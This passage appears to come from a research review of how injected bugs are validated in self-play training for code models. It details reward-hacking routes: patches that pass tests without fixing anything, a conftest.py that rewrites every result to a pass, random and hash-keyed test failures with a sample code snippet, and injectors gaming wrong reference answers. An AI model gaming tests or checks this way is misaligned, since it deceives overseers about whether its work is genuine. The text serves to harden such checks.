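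Its equivalence detector is a single prompt to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. The model receives both versions of the code and answers "yes" if they will always do the same thing. Otherwise it answers "no" and explains how they could differ. The team compared its answers with human judgments on a sample of mutants, counting "unsure" as "equivalent".

The detector's precision was 0.79, meaning that 79% of the edits it called equivalent really were. Its recall was 0.47, meaning that it recognised 47% of the equivalent edits. If used as a validity check, it would wrongly accept the other 53% as genuine changes, and it would wrongly reject 17 of the 222 genuine changes, or about 8%.

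Two simple steps made the detector much more accurate. The first removed mutants that were identical to the original, which made up 25% of those that compiled and passed the existing tests. The second stripped out comments that the bug-writing model had added. In 93 of the 381 mutants that people inspected, the model had only added a comment, such as one describing a bug that skips a check for inactive users. The detector often judged these mutants to be real bugs because of the comment. With both steps, precision rose to 0.95 and recall to 0.96, which corresponds to a false acceptance rate of about 4% and a false rejection rate of about 3%.

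Foster and colleagues warn against reading this as skill at judging equivalence. Most of their mutants were obviously different or the same, and only 10 of the 381 made the human assessor hesitate. An injector rewarded for fooling the detector would presumably produce more cases like those ten. The misleading comments are also a concern, because nobody had trained that model to deceive. A check that relies on a model's reading of the code should at least remove comments first.

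Prompting worked badly on more conventional mutants. Shu and colleagues tested detectors on 3,302 pairs of Java methods and 1,088 pairs of C methods, with all comments removed. They averaged the recall on equivalent pairs with the recall on non-equivalent pairs, so a detector that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

| Detector | Java: precision | Java: recall | C: precision | C: recall |
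|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing compiled code (best version for each language) | 51.3% | 51.8% | 5.9% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4, asked directly | 67.4% | 53.8% | 54.6% | 51.4% |
| UniXCoder, a small code model trained for the task | 94.3% | 81.8% | 85.9% | 91.9% |
| CodeT5+, a larger code model trained for the task | 89.3% | 82.8% | 90.9% | 92.3% |

The compiler scores look worse than they should because the study counted every pair that failed to compile as an error. The GPT-4 result comes from a June 2023 version, so it is weak evidence of what current models can do. The trained detectors learned from half of the mutants of 19 Java and 18 C programs and were tested on the other half, so they may do worse on unfamiliar code. They are fast, though. UniXCoder took about 0.04 seconds per Java pair, compared with 2.35 seconds for the best compiler method.

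Straubinger and colleagues found the opposite mistake. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 7,380 mutants from ten Python projects. In the most elaborate set-up, the model hypothesized how a mutant would behave, ran an experiment, and drew a conclusion, repeating this up to ten times. It could declare a mutant equivalent at any point, but it had to keep looking for a test that would kill the mutant.

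At least one set-up labelled 2,427 of the mutants equivalent. The model's own targeted tests killed 1,086 of these, and its tests for other mutants killed another 599. The team examined 122 of the remaining 742 by hand and killed 98 with simple tests. From this sample they estimate that only about 146 of the 2,427, or 6%, were really equivalent. A validity check that relied on these labels would have rejected more than 2,000 genuine flaws.

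The model seems to have treated its failure to find a test as evidence that none existed. A stronger model would fail less often, but this inference would be just as weak.

A detector may still be useful after the tests have run, for sorting the edits that no test exposed. The injector would be penalized for the clearly equivalent ones, and the rest would be tested further. A sorting error would lose some training signal, but it could not cause a harmless edit to be certified as a bug.

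### Genuine bugs that the tests miss

Thin test suites reject many edits. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) produced candidate bugs for 128 Python repositories in several ways and kept the 50.1% that broke at least one existing test. The share was 56.0% for bugs requested outright from a language model and 40.2% for random mechanical changes, such as removing a condition. The rejected candidates either changed nothing important or changed something that no test covered, and the figures don't separate the two.

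The range of 4% to 39% for equivalent mutants allows a rough estimate of the false rejection rate. If 39 of every 100 mechanical changes were equivalent, 61 would be genuine and the tests would catch 40 of them, missing about a third. If only 4 were equivalent, the tests would miss 58% of the genuine ones. The range comes from other tools and other programs, so these numbers only show that the rate could easily be large.

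In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) studied the same weakness by asking a model to write patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. The model attempted 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of repair tasks from real projects. A patch counted as wrong only if it behaved differently from the project's own fix when both ran on the same inputs.

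With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks accepted at least one such patch, and the share rose to 57.8% with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. Some of these patches may be valid alternatives to the official fix. On a stricter count, which requires a difference on an input the issue describes, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 21.8% of the tasks. The tasks come from only two projects, but newer benchmarks have the same problem. SWE-bench Pro V2 accepted wrong patches on 23 of 100 sampled tasks, even though its maintainers had just spent 404 hours on repairs.

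The attacker also produced false flaws, returning correct code when asked for wrong code. When Rajan did not show it the official fix, 28 of its 91 passing patches were that fix, which only comparing the patches with the fix revealed.

Because the attacker deliberately searched for gaps in the tests, these rates don't measure how often the tests would miss an ordinary bug. A model learning to repair code can earn reward through such a gap, but when an injector makes an error there, the tests register no error and most systems penalize the injector.

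This pushes the injector towards loud bugs. Suppose the tests catch 95% of loud bugs and 20% of subtle ones, while the critic misses 10% of loud bugs and 40% of subtle ones. The injector then wins with 9.5% of its loud bugs but only 8% of its subtle ones, even though the critic has far more to learn from the subtle ones. Requiring a minimum number of failing tests, as Self-play SWE-RL does, adds to this pressure because it rejects any bug that only one test would catch.

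The SWE-smith data show a similar pattern without any injector training. Bugs that undid real pull requests broke a median of three tests, and only 33.8% of the candidates passed the check. Combinations of several bugs broke a median of 15 tests, and 96.9% passed. Passing easily was no sign of quality either. Of the four basic types of bug, those that a model wrote on request passed most often, but an agent trained on their repairs solved only 5.7% of a set of real tasks, against 9.2% for an agent trained on the undone pull requests. (The margins of error were about 1.5 to 1.7 points.)

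### More tests, more inputs and hidden tests

Language models can write additional tests cheaply. Straubinger and colleagues found that tests written in a single attempt killed around 60% of mutants, while tests written with up to ten rounds of revision killed around 80%. For all 7,380 mutants, the single attempts cost about $5 and the revised ones between $37 and $59. Foster and colleagues found that 277 of their 571 new tests caught a bug while running only lines of code that the old tests already ran. A developer who judged a test suite by the share of lines it runs would have seen no need for these tests.

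Many generated tests are wrong. Rajan had a model write tests to block the wrong patches, and 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result failed on the project's own fix. Some imported the wrong module, and others asserted the opposite of the documented behaviour. If a validity check counted such failures without first running the test on the original code, almost any harmless edit would look like a bug.

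Running each test on the original first removes these cases. Rajan then asked a model judge whether the remaining tests blocked the wrong patches. The judge was wrong in 16 of the 42 cases where it answered yes and execution could check the answer. Injection systems don't need this judge, because they have both versions of the program and can run the test on each.

They do have to decide whether the test writer may see the edit. A writer who sees Edit A will immediately think of a list that contains n, but one who sees Edit B and has to find a difference will think of NaN, or of replacing a built-in function. One compromise would be to show the writer the edit but have something else confirm that the task allows the test input. Running tests can't confirm this, because it is a judgment about the task.

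A second remedy is to run the original and the edited program on many inputs and compare the results. This requires no expected answers, but the choice of inputs is crucial. Suppose a script compares Edit A with the original on lists of ten random whole numbers from 0 to 9, with n in the same range. Each list has about a 65% chance of containing n and exposing the edit, so a dozen lists are practically certain to expose it. If the script draws random decimals instead, n will almost never appear in a list, and Edit A could go undetected through a million comparisons.

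Such comparisons also turn up many differences that are not errors. Rajan examined 873 patches from a coding agent's training data, all of which had passed their tests. A model wrote 6 to 12 inputs for each task and marked those the issue described. The audit ran the official fix twice, to remove inputs with unstable results, and then ran the agent's patch. Calling the model for this training set cost about $46.

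Of the 873 patches, 530 behaved differently from the official fix on some input, and 169 did so on an input that the issue described. A model reviewer classified 60 of those 169 as wrong and 91 as harmless, and left 18 undecided. The harmless differences were mostly in ordering, formatting or random draws. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the official fix did. A second reviewer was stricter, and no person labelled the cases. These patches were attempted repairs, so the proportions would differ for inserted bugs. Even so, if every difference from the original counted as an error, an injector could learn to reorder results or change their format.

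The third remedy is to hide some tests from the injector. Wei and colleagues suggest splitting the tests into public and private sets, mainly because their solver sees all the tests and might learn to satisfy only those. A split could also restrain the injector. If an edit had to fail both a test the injector chose and one it had never seen, the injector could no longer get the edit accepted by exploiting a quirk in a single test.

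Such a check would again reject subtle bugs that only one test in the suite can detect, because that test is in either the public half or the private half, not both. Hidden tests would therefore work best in a suite that already covers most behaviour several times, and a developer with a thin suite would have to write more tests before hiding any.

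## Random, hidden or unrepairable failures that pass the tests

Running tests works as a check because the same program should give the same result every time and a repair should make the failing test pass. An injector could violate both expectations. In an appendix on Self-play SWE-RL, Wei and colleagues analyze how far a very capable injector could go in doing so. Their analysis is theoretical and describes what the rules allow, not anything their injector did in training.

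One argument is that more self-play keeps producing stronger players in chess or Go because the only way to win is to play better. But in the game between an injector and a solver, the injector can get its best possible reward with tasks that teach the solver nothing.

### The solve rate an injector would choose

The injector gets the highest reward when exactly one of the eight repair attempts succeeds, and loses 0.8 when none does. But it can only influence the probability *p* that an attempt succeeds, and at *p* = 1/8 all eight attempts would fail about a third of the time.

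Let *G* be the number of attempts and *α* the penalty for a bug that the solver always or never repairs (8 and 0.8 in the experiments). For any other solve rate *s*, the reward is 1 − (1 + *α*)*s*. This formula also gives the right value, −*α*, when every attempt succeeds. The one exception is zero successes, where the formula gives 1 but the injector receives −*α*, which is 1 + *α* less. That happens with probability (1 − *p*)^*G*. Since the solve rate averages *p*, the expected reward is

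1 − (1 + *α*)(*p* + (1 − *p*)^*G*).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best success probability:

*p* = 1 − *G*^(−1/(*G* − 1)).

For eight attempts, the best rate is about 0.26, which gives the injector an average reward of 0.37. Wei and colleagues read a value of about 0.2 off their plot. The difference hardly matters, because the curve is so flat there that a rate of 0.2 still gives a reward of 0.34. The best rate depends only on the number of attempts, not on the penalty *α*. It is 0.37 for four attempts and 0.17 for sixteen.

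Changing the reward only changes which success rate an injector can target. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tried a rule that gives the highest reward when half of the attempts succeed. An injector exploiting that rule would aim for a 50% success rate.

The solver's pass rate on a genuine bug is unlikely to stay at 26%, because the solver gets better at repairing it. But if a test passes at random 26% of the time, the solver's reward depends on luck, and training reinforces whatever the lucky attempts happened to contain. The solver can't raise this pass rate but could lower it by breaking something else, so it has no reason to change the code.

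### A coin flip in the tests or in the code

The most direct version is a test that passes or fails at random, regardless of the program. It can make a harmless edit look like a bug by passing on the original and failing on the edited version. A single such test does this at most a quarter of the time, but with ten tests that each pass half the time, at least one does it 94% of the time.

If the injector can't change the tests, it can make the program behave randomly instead. Edit D, for example, makes `count_at_most` return a wrong count one time in four. Suppose the tests call the function five times and require all five answers to be right. Unchanged, Edit D passes 24% of the time, which is almost exactly the injector's target pass rate.

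However, Edit D is a poor choice against a competent solver, which will delete the random branch. The solve rate then goes to 100% and the injector receives −0.8. Wei and colleagues therefore add a second step, in which the injector obfuscates the whole codebase until the solver can no longer find the change.

If an injector hides a random failure in the code, the defect is real, so a check that accepts it has not made a mistake in the usual sense. But a critic that can't find the defect learns nothing about defects of that kind, and may even learn to report an error in any code that is hard to read.

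Random failures also undermine inverse mutation testing, which restores one changed file at a time and should otherwise expose most of the obfuscated files as harmless padding. Suppose ten tests each pass 87% of the time by chance, so that all ten pass together about a quarter of the time. A test that failed once will probably pass on the next run whichever file the system restores, which makes the padding look like part of the bug.

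### What reruns catch

The obvious defence is to run the same code several times and reject it if the results differ. The table shows how often code that randomly passes 26% of the time would escape rejection because all its runs happened to agree.

| Runs of the same code | Chance that all agree |
|---|---|
| 2 | 62% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 10 | 5% |

An injector in training would adapt to the reruns. Suppose the check requires the edited program to fail every time, and a rejected edit gets a reward of −1. If the check runs the program once, the coin flip with the highest average reward passes the tests about 19% of the time and averages 0.07. (The figure of 0.37 above assumed that the check had already accepted the flaw.) If the check runs the program five times, the best coin flip passes the tests about 9% of the time and averages −0.38, which is still better than the −0.8 the injector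 gets for a genuine bug that the solver always repairs.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained one model, under two sets of instructions, to write short Python programs and to predict what they would print. The model's reward for writing was higher when the predictions were wrong. A filter admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the filter, and with rewards based on the true output, accuracy rose from about 14% to 71%. Without the filter, it fell to 0.2%.

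The unfiltered training data had filled up with programs whose output depended on side effects, on how Python displays decimals, or on hash randomization, which can change the order in which a set of words prints each time a program runs. The filter also removed programs that crashed, so random output wasn't the only difference between the two training runs. But when Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny language whose programs always give the same output, the unfiltered run ended at 50%, close to its starting point of 53%, which suggests that ambiguous output caused much of the damage in Python.

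Comparing the outputs of two runs probably catches more random failures than running a test suite twice. A set of ten words can print in millions of orders, so two random outputs rarely match, but two pass-or-fail results often do. A check therefore catches more with each rerun if it compares the values a program returns as well as whether the tests pass.

Some test results are unstable before an injector changes any code. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran candidate training tasks three times and discarded the inconsistent ones, which removed 6.8% of the tasks from SWE-Gym and 9.4% from SWE-rebench, two collections of real repair tasks. Rare failures take far more runs to find. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) ran one project's test suite 10,000 times per release. If a test fails once in a thousand runs, ten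 reruns have only about a 1% chance of revealing it. Such a test could occasionally make a harmless edit pass as a genuine flaw, but an injector would gain little by aiming for one, because the test would almost never fail when the check ran it.

Developers can also fix the random seed, the starting value from which a program generates its random numbers, so that the same program gives the same result each time. The result may still change when a solver adds an unrelated line that draws one more random number. Reruns with a fixed seed can therefore agree even though the result depends on chance.

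### A failure keyed to the text of the code

Wei and colleagues describe a deliberate version of this trick. The test computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the program's text, and uses it as the seed. For the running example, the test might look like this:

```python
def test_count_at_most():
    code = fingerprint("count.py")
    assert code == ORIGINAL or random.Random(code).random() < 0.26
```

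The test never calls `count_at_most`. It passes if the file is identical to the original, and otherwise its result depends on a number derived from the file's text. The same text always gives the same number, so rerunning the test would not change the result. About 74% of harmless edits fail, and an injector whose edit passed could add a space and try again. The solver's attempts differ in their text, so each has its own chance of passing, about 26%.

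A check can expose this by changing the edited program's text without changing its behaviour, for example by adding a comment or a blank line. If the bug is genuine, every reformatted copy still fails. With the hash-keyed test, each copy has a 26% chance of passing, so five copies all fail only 22% of the time.

Reformatting the original works much better. Every reformatted copy of a correct program should pass, but the special exemption covers only the exact original text. With the hash-keyed test, two reformatted copies both pass about 7% of the time and five all pass about 0.1% of the time, so a few extra test runs would be enough to catch it.

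An injector could compute the fingerprint after removing comments and spacing. The check would then have to rename variables or reorder independent lines, which is harder to do without changing behaviour. It might be easier to look for tests or programs that read their own source code, since these are unusual. Some are legitimate, such as tests that enforce a formatting style, and these would also fail on reformatted copies.

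The hash-keyed failure is much less likely than an ordinary coin flip to arise by accident. Wei and colleagues remark that even a superintelligent injector might not find the best strategies if it were unaware of its own situation. That is plausible for the hash-keyed failure, which needs several parts that earn no reward separately. But an injector can produce an unstable failure without that awareness. Deleting a sorting step or a lock between two processes will sometimes create one, and reward can then reinforce such deletions.

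### Who supplies the test script and the parser

Self-play SWE-RL would reject the hash-keyed test above if it were added as a new test file, because it accepts only test files from the original repository. It also restores the original versions of those files before grading a repair, so the solver cannot pass by weakening the tests.

The injector writes the test script and the parser. The script could set an option that makes some tests fail, or run the tests in a different order depending on the code. The parser could misreport a result. The system checks the parser, but one that works correctly on the original program could behave differently later.

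Files that the tests load are another gap. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in SWE-bench, the benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified comes. SWE-bench also restores the listed test files before grading but leaves other new files in place, and the testing tool pytest automatically loads any file called `conftest.py`. A nine-line `conftest.py` can therefore overwrite every test result with a pass, which solves almost the whole benchmark without repairing anything.

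An injector would use the same route in reverse, by adding a file that makes passing tests fail. Restoring the listed test files would not remove this file. It would even pass inverse mutation testing, since removing it makes the failing tests pass.

The system can prevent this by supplying the script and parser itself and running them where no submitted file can affect them. Wei and colleagues let the injector write these tools so that their method would work on any repository without preparation, so this change would make the method less general. SWE-growth gives up some of this generality by using each issue's own tests.

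### One dial for difficulty

None of these repairs would stop what Wei and colleagues call a tunnel-vision challenger, an injector that finds one way to adjust difficulty and uses only that. Their example outside software is long multiplication, where adding digits makes the problem as hard as desired. In code, the injector could hide one type of bug under more and more obfuscation, or chain several bugs together and require the solver to fix them all.

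Suppose the solver fixes each bug in a chain 80% of the time. A chain of six then has a solve rate of 26%. If the solver improves to 90%, the injector can keep nearly the same solve rate by using a chain of 13, and at 95% by using a chain of 26. Every bug in the chain is genuine, so a validity check won't reject it. The solver learns at first, but only about one kind of bug.

Something close to this has happened in training, though for theorem proving rather than bug injection. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to write theorems and another to prove them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. When the first model's reward depended only on the prover's solve rate, its theorems became long and artificial. More than 80% ended up with conclusions of the form "this or that or that", which are harder to handle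 but taught the prover little.

To repair this, Bailey and colleagues added a third model, the guide, which scores each theorem for clarity and for relevance to a problem the prover hasn't yet solved. The total reward is this score multiplied by the reward for difficulty. With the guide, the share of "or" conclusions stayed near that of the original problems. The team wrote the guide's instructions after noting the faults in a long trial run, so the guide mainly protects against faults that someone has already seen.

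Another approach is to reward tasks for what the solver learns from them. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a new task if it would change the solver in the same direction as a trusted reference task. In one experiment, the model writing the tasks could see the reference theorem and soon learned to copy it. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies, whereas with an ordinary difficulty reward the share had fallen below 1% by iteration 40. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, propose measuring the diversity of the whole set of tasks, which targets tunnel vision more directly than scoring each task.

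### Flaws that no solver repairs

A solve rate of zero is ambiguous. The bug may be genuine but too hard for this solver. It may depend on a requirement that nobody could infer from the repository. Or the tests may reject every repair except the original code.

Such flaws are common. Before designing SWE-growth's reward, Liang and colleagues had their solver attempt 63 injected bugs four times each. It failed every attempt on 47, succeeded every time on 3, and had mixed results on 13. The solver learns by comparing its successful and failed attempts at the same bug, so it could learn only from the 13 with mixed results.

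A stronger teacher model then tried the 47 bugs four times each. It repaired 17 at least once, and 9 of those at least twice, so at least 17 of the 47 were probably hard but fair. The other 30 remain unexplained. Two models each failed four times to repair them, but a better model might succeed.

Some bugs look unrepairable only because the solver had few attempts. A solver that repairs a bug 10% of the time will fail four attempts in a row about two times in three. In a separate set of tasks, however, Liang and colleagues raised the number of attempts from four to eight, and the share that the solver never repaired fell only from 34.9% to 32.1%. Demonstrations may help more than extra attempts. After a short round of training on the teacher's repairs, the solver succeeded on some attempts but not others for three of five bugs that it had previously always failed.

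Restoring the original code makes the tests pass, which proves that an injected bug has a repair but not that anyone could find it. Suppose the original program waits 370 milliseconds before retrying, the injector changes this to 410, and a test expects exactly 370. If no documentation mentions the number, a solver can only guess. The hash-keyed test is the extreme case because it contains an exemption for the original code, so the original always passes while an equally correct program may fail.

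A repair by a model that has never seen the original is much better evidence. SWE-growth's teacher provides such repairs, but they are a weaker safeguard against random failures. Suppose no model can repair a failure, but the tests pass 26% of the time anyway. If the teacher and solver each make four attempts, the teacher will by luck do well enough relative to the solver to earn the injector its reward about 21% of the time. If the tests pass 60% of the time, the figure is about 36%. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one attempt can decide whether a task qualifies. Running the tests several times on each repair would distinguish real repairs from lucky passes with less computation than adding attempts.

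Repair may be the wrong standard for flaws meant for a critic. If an injector deletes a complicated function, the gap is easy to spot but very hard to fill, whereas a single changed comparison is trivial to repair once someone has found it. A system that discards every unrepaired flaw therefore loses some good material for critics. For them, it is more relevant whether an independent reader can find the error and explain which requirement it violates.

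### Limiting the injector or hardening the check

Wei and colleagues recommend keeping self-play shallow, with an injector that works from large and varied collections of real code and stays close to the strategy in its instructions during training. They also advise against using self-play to improve a model's natural language without continued exposure to human language.

Training on real code makes the injector less likely to fixate on a narrow range of bugs, because it has more kinds to imitate. This does little to prevent random failures, which an injector can add to any repository. Limiting how much training can change the injector would help with both problems, but it would also restrict the adaptation that makes a trained injector useful. The reported runs lasted only 150 training steps, so the absence of these strategies there is weak evidence about longer training.

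The alternative is to attack the check before the injector does. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), one model looks for ways to pass a task's tests without doing the task, and another repairs the tests. First, the system moves the tests to a separate environment and copies over only the files the task should produce. The attacking model then reads the check's code and tries to cheat. When it succeeds, the repairing model proposes a change, and the attacker tries again on the new version.

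A repair counts only if a reviewer agrees that it doesn't weaken the tests or change the task, known honest solutions still pass, and a model that has seen neither the check nor a solution can complete the task. The table shows the results for 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. GPT-5.6-Luna, a small OpenAI model, did the hardening, and the stronger Claude Opus 5 then attacked the result.

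| Share of attempts that succeed | Original check | After moving the tests | After the full process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheating with published exploits as hints | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Cheating with access to the check's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Solving the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

The third row is probably the most relevant to injectors. An injector may never see the check's code, but during training it finds out thousands of times which edits pass, and in Self-play SWE-RL it writes part of the check itself. A success rate of 63.1% would leave it plenty to exploit.

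Alternating between attacks and repairs works better than making one large repair. When Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks per task and fixed them all at once, 72.5% of attacks with access to the code still succeeded. In one task, the attacker disabled a comparison function that the tests imported from a library. The repairing model wrote its own function, the attacker overwrote that too, and the next repair put the comparison directly into the test. Dropping all three safeguards reduced cheating slightly further, to 57.5%, but honest success fell to 71.2% because the repairs had started to reject correct work.

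Patching a benchmark has limited effect when its basic design is unsafe. Wang and colleagues repaired ten benchmarks and attacked them again. The original exploit almost always stopped working, but the share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. In the others, including SWE-bench Verified, the tests still relied on something that the tested program could change. On four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of hackable tasks below 10%.

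The agents in these experiments try to make failing work pass, whereas an injector tries to make harmless work fail. The same process could run in the other direction. The attacker would submit harmless edits and look for ones that the check accepts as errors, starting with coin flips and hash-keyed failures. As a safeguard, the check would have to keep accepting a collection of genuine flaws after every repair, including subtle ones like Edit A. It would help to add new flaws from someone who hasn't seen the repaired check, because a repair can fit the known examples and still reject the next genuine bug.

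## Checking against a reference answer or by the effect on later steps

Developers can't run a worked solution to a mathematics problem the way they run a program, but they often have a reference answer, which is a stored answer they treat as correct. They use it to check injected errors in two ways. The simpler check counts a solution as flawed if its final answer differs from the reference answer. In the other check, a solver continues several times from a single altered step, and the step counts as an error if the solver no longer reaches the reference answer.

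Both checks detect an error by its consequences, without examining the reasoning itself, so an injector can search for edits that have those consequences but are not errors.

### What a final answer can miss

One example question is "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 3?" There are 50 multiples of 2, 33 multiples of 3, and 16 multiples of both, so the answer is 50 + 33 − 16 = 67. The table shows how the final-answer check would treat five solutions.

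| Solution | Reference answer | Check's ruling | What is actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 + 33 − 17 = 66 | 67 | Flawed | One count |
| 50 + 33 − 16 = 67, "so the answer is 68" | 67 | Flawed | Only the last line |
| 50 + 34 − 17 = 67 | 67 | Not flawed | Two counts, whose errors cancel |
| 50 + 33 − 16 = 67, written "sixty-seven" | 67 | Flawed, if the check compares text | Nothing |
| 50 + 33 − 16 = 67 | 66 (a mistake) | Flawed | Nothing |

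The third solution is a genuine flaw that the check rejects. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) found such cases, correct answers with wrong reasoning, in training data that a filter had selected by outcome alone. The last two solutions are false flaws. The second is wrong, so the check correctly accepts it, but a critic would learn little about faulty reasoning from it.

### The Hide and Seek Game

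Zou and colleagues train an injector under this check in their Hide and Seek Game. The injector, "Sneaky", is given only the problem and writes a whole wrong solution instead of editing a correct one. The critic, "Diagnosis", gets that solution and the reference answer and writes a report on the error. A third model, which isn't trained, then tries to correct the solution using the report, without access to the problem. The injector and the critic are the same 4-billion-parameter model with different instructions.

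Every reward in the game combines a main goal *m* with a secondary goal *s*:

*R*(*m*, *s*) = max(*m*, 0.05) · (0.6 + 0.4*s*).

The injector's main goal is a final answer that differs from the reference answer, and its secondary goal is for the critic and the correction to fail. The critic's main goal is the right verdict on whether the solution contains an error, with the final-answer check deciding which verdict is right. Its secondary goal is a successful correction. For solutions of acceptable format and length, the formulas work out as follows:

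| Outcome | Injector earns | Critic earns |
|---|---|---|
| The answer matches the reference answer | At most 0.05 | Up to 1.00 for reporting no error |
| The answer differs, the critic reports an error, and the correction succeeds | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| The answer differs, the critic reports an error, and the correction fails | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| The answer differs and the critic reports no error | 0.99 | 0.03 |

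Most of the injector's reward comes from passing the check, so even a genuine flaw that the critic catches earns 0.61. A false flaw would earn more on average only if the check accepted more than about 60% of such flaws. In SPC, the system of Chen and colleagues, that threshold is zero when the critic is perfect. The drawback is that an obvious mistake can also earn the injector 0.61.

### Changed endings and open admissions

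Zou and colleagues compared three ways of training the injector: plain reinforcement learning with no opponent, training with a reward model (one trained to score how good an answer is) as the opponent, and the full game. They then sorted the injectors' solutions to mathematics problems from the NuminaMath-TIR collection by two kinds of low-effort error. In Type A, the reasoning is correct but the final answer differs from the reference answer. In Type B, the text contains open hints or mistakes that are easy to spot.

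With plain reinforcement learning, 31.9% of the solutions were Type A. These fell into two groups, 8.5% and 23.4% of all solutions, and one group also had Type B errors, so either 8.5% or 23.4% were wrong only in the ending. When the reward model was the opponent, 94.6% were Type B, and with the full game, 92.6% were neither type.

The paper doesn't say who sorted the solutions or whether a second reader agreed, and people can disagree about whether a mistake is easy to spot. There seem to have been 94 problems, since a comparison of critics on the same test set covers 94 and all the reported shares fit that number. If so, 31.9% is 30 solutions and 92.6% is 87. With so few problems, sampling error alone means the true value of the first figure could be anywhere from about 23% to 42%.

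Still, the difference between the three injectors is too large to be due to chance in sampling, and it makes sense given the rewards. Without an opponent, any wrong answer of the right form earned full reward, so a model that could solve a problem only had to change the last line. According to Zou and colleagues, the reward model tended to favour answers that admitted a mistake or that started out correct and then went wrong. The injector trained against it learned to write such answers, so it was exploiting its opponent more than the check.

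The full game's 92.6% is good evidence against lazy errors but little evidence against false flaws. A correct solution to a problem with a wrong reference answer fits the definition of Type A, and the paper doesn't count such solutions separately. On the other measure of quality, five models failed to correct an average of 56% of the full game's solutions, compared with 39% for the reward-model version and 27% for plain reinforcement learning. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign of subtler errors, but false flaws would also raise the failure rate, because correcting an already correct solution could produce the wrong reference answer only by accident. The team also chose the final version of the injector by how rarely its solutions could be corrected.

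Reports from the trained critic, which had been shown the reference answers, raised the success rate on this test set to between 61% and 70%, depending on the model. The remaining third or so may be due to hard errors, clumsy corrections, or solutions that had no error. Some failures are probably also due to the correcting model's lack of knowledge about the problem.

Some errors from the full game are crude. In an example from the *Model Card for Hide and Seek Game (HSG) Framework*, the problem is to find the area of a 10 by 5 centimetre rectangle. The injector correctly works out 50, subtracts 10 for no reason, halves the result and answers 20. The injector's instructions, also given in the card, require the final answer to follow from the flawed reasoning. That should rule out changed endings, but trivial errors appeared in training despite instructions against them.

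### Wrong reference answers as targets

The best target for an injector is a problem with a wrong reference answer. If the stored answer to the divisibility question is 66 but the correct answer is 67, the check counts a correct solution as flawed. An honest critic finds no error in that solution, so the injector wins.

A few wrong reference answers can account for a large share of the injector's wins. In a set of 1,000 problems with 20 wrong reference answers, an injector might write genuine flaws for the other 980 and correct solutions for those 20. If the critic catches 95% of the genuine flaws and never objects to a correct solution, the injector wins 49 times with genuine flaws and 20 times with correct solutions. The correct solutions then make up 29% of its wins, although they come from only 2% of the problems.

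To do this, the injector has to behave differently on those 20 problems, because a correct solution to any other problem fails the check. In the Hide and Seek Game, each update compares eight attempts at the same problem. When the reference answer is wrong and the critic is honest, a correct solution gets the highest reward of the eight, and training makes correct solutions to that problem more likely. If the problem comes up again, or if wrong reference answers are concentrated in a recognisable kind of problem, the injector can learn which problems to solve correctly.

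An injector can game the check much more easily if it sees the reference answer. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) includes a baseline whose sneaky prover receives the reference answer and an instruction to end on a different one. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that can solve the problem could notice this and follow the instruction by giving a correct solution. Seeing the reference answer also makes it easy to change only the last line.

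An injector could gain even more by writing answers in an unusual form, because this works on every problem. If the check doesn't recognise "sixty-seven" as 67, the injector can solve each problem correctly, spell out the result and have it counted as a flaw. Developers can fix this by converting answers to a standard form and rejecting any that don't convert, but this doesn't fix a wrong reference answer.

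In the Hide and Seek Game, the critic sees the reference answer and is told that it may contain errors. When the reference answer is wrong, a critic that passes a correct solution earns 0.03, while one that reports an error whenever the solution's answer differs from the reference earns at least 0.60. Training therefore favours a critic that trusts the reference answer. This reduces the injector's advantage, but only because the critic no longer judges the solution on its merits.

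### Judging a step by what follows it

A reference answer covers only the end of a solution, but Chen and colleagues wanted a critic that judges individual steps. In their check, the model that wrote the original solution completes it several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as an error if at least 75% of completions from the original step reach the right answer and none from the altered step do.

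Neither the paper nor the documentation of the released code gives the number of completions, which the paper calls *N*. The appendix mentions 4 and 16, but these are numbers of complete solutions generated for each problem before the injector alters anything. The value of *N* matters because "none of four" is much weaker evidence than "none of sixteen".

How the team chose problems also affects the check. A solver first attempted each problem four times, and the team dropped those it never solved. About 90% of the training data came from problems the solver got right only once or twice. The solver often fails on such problems even when nobody has tampered with the solution.

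The 75% requirement limits the damage from this. Suppose the injector merely rewords a step and the solver succeeds half the time from either version. With four completions each, the original step reaches 75% by luck about 31% of the time, and all four completions from the reworded step fail about 6% of the time. Both happen in only 2% of cases, or 0.06% with eight completions each, so simple rewording is a poor strategy.

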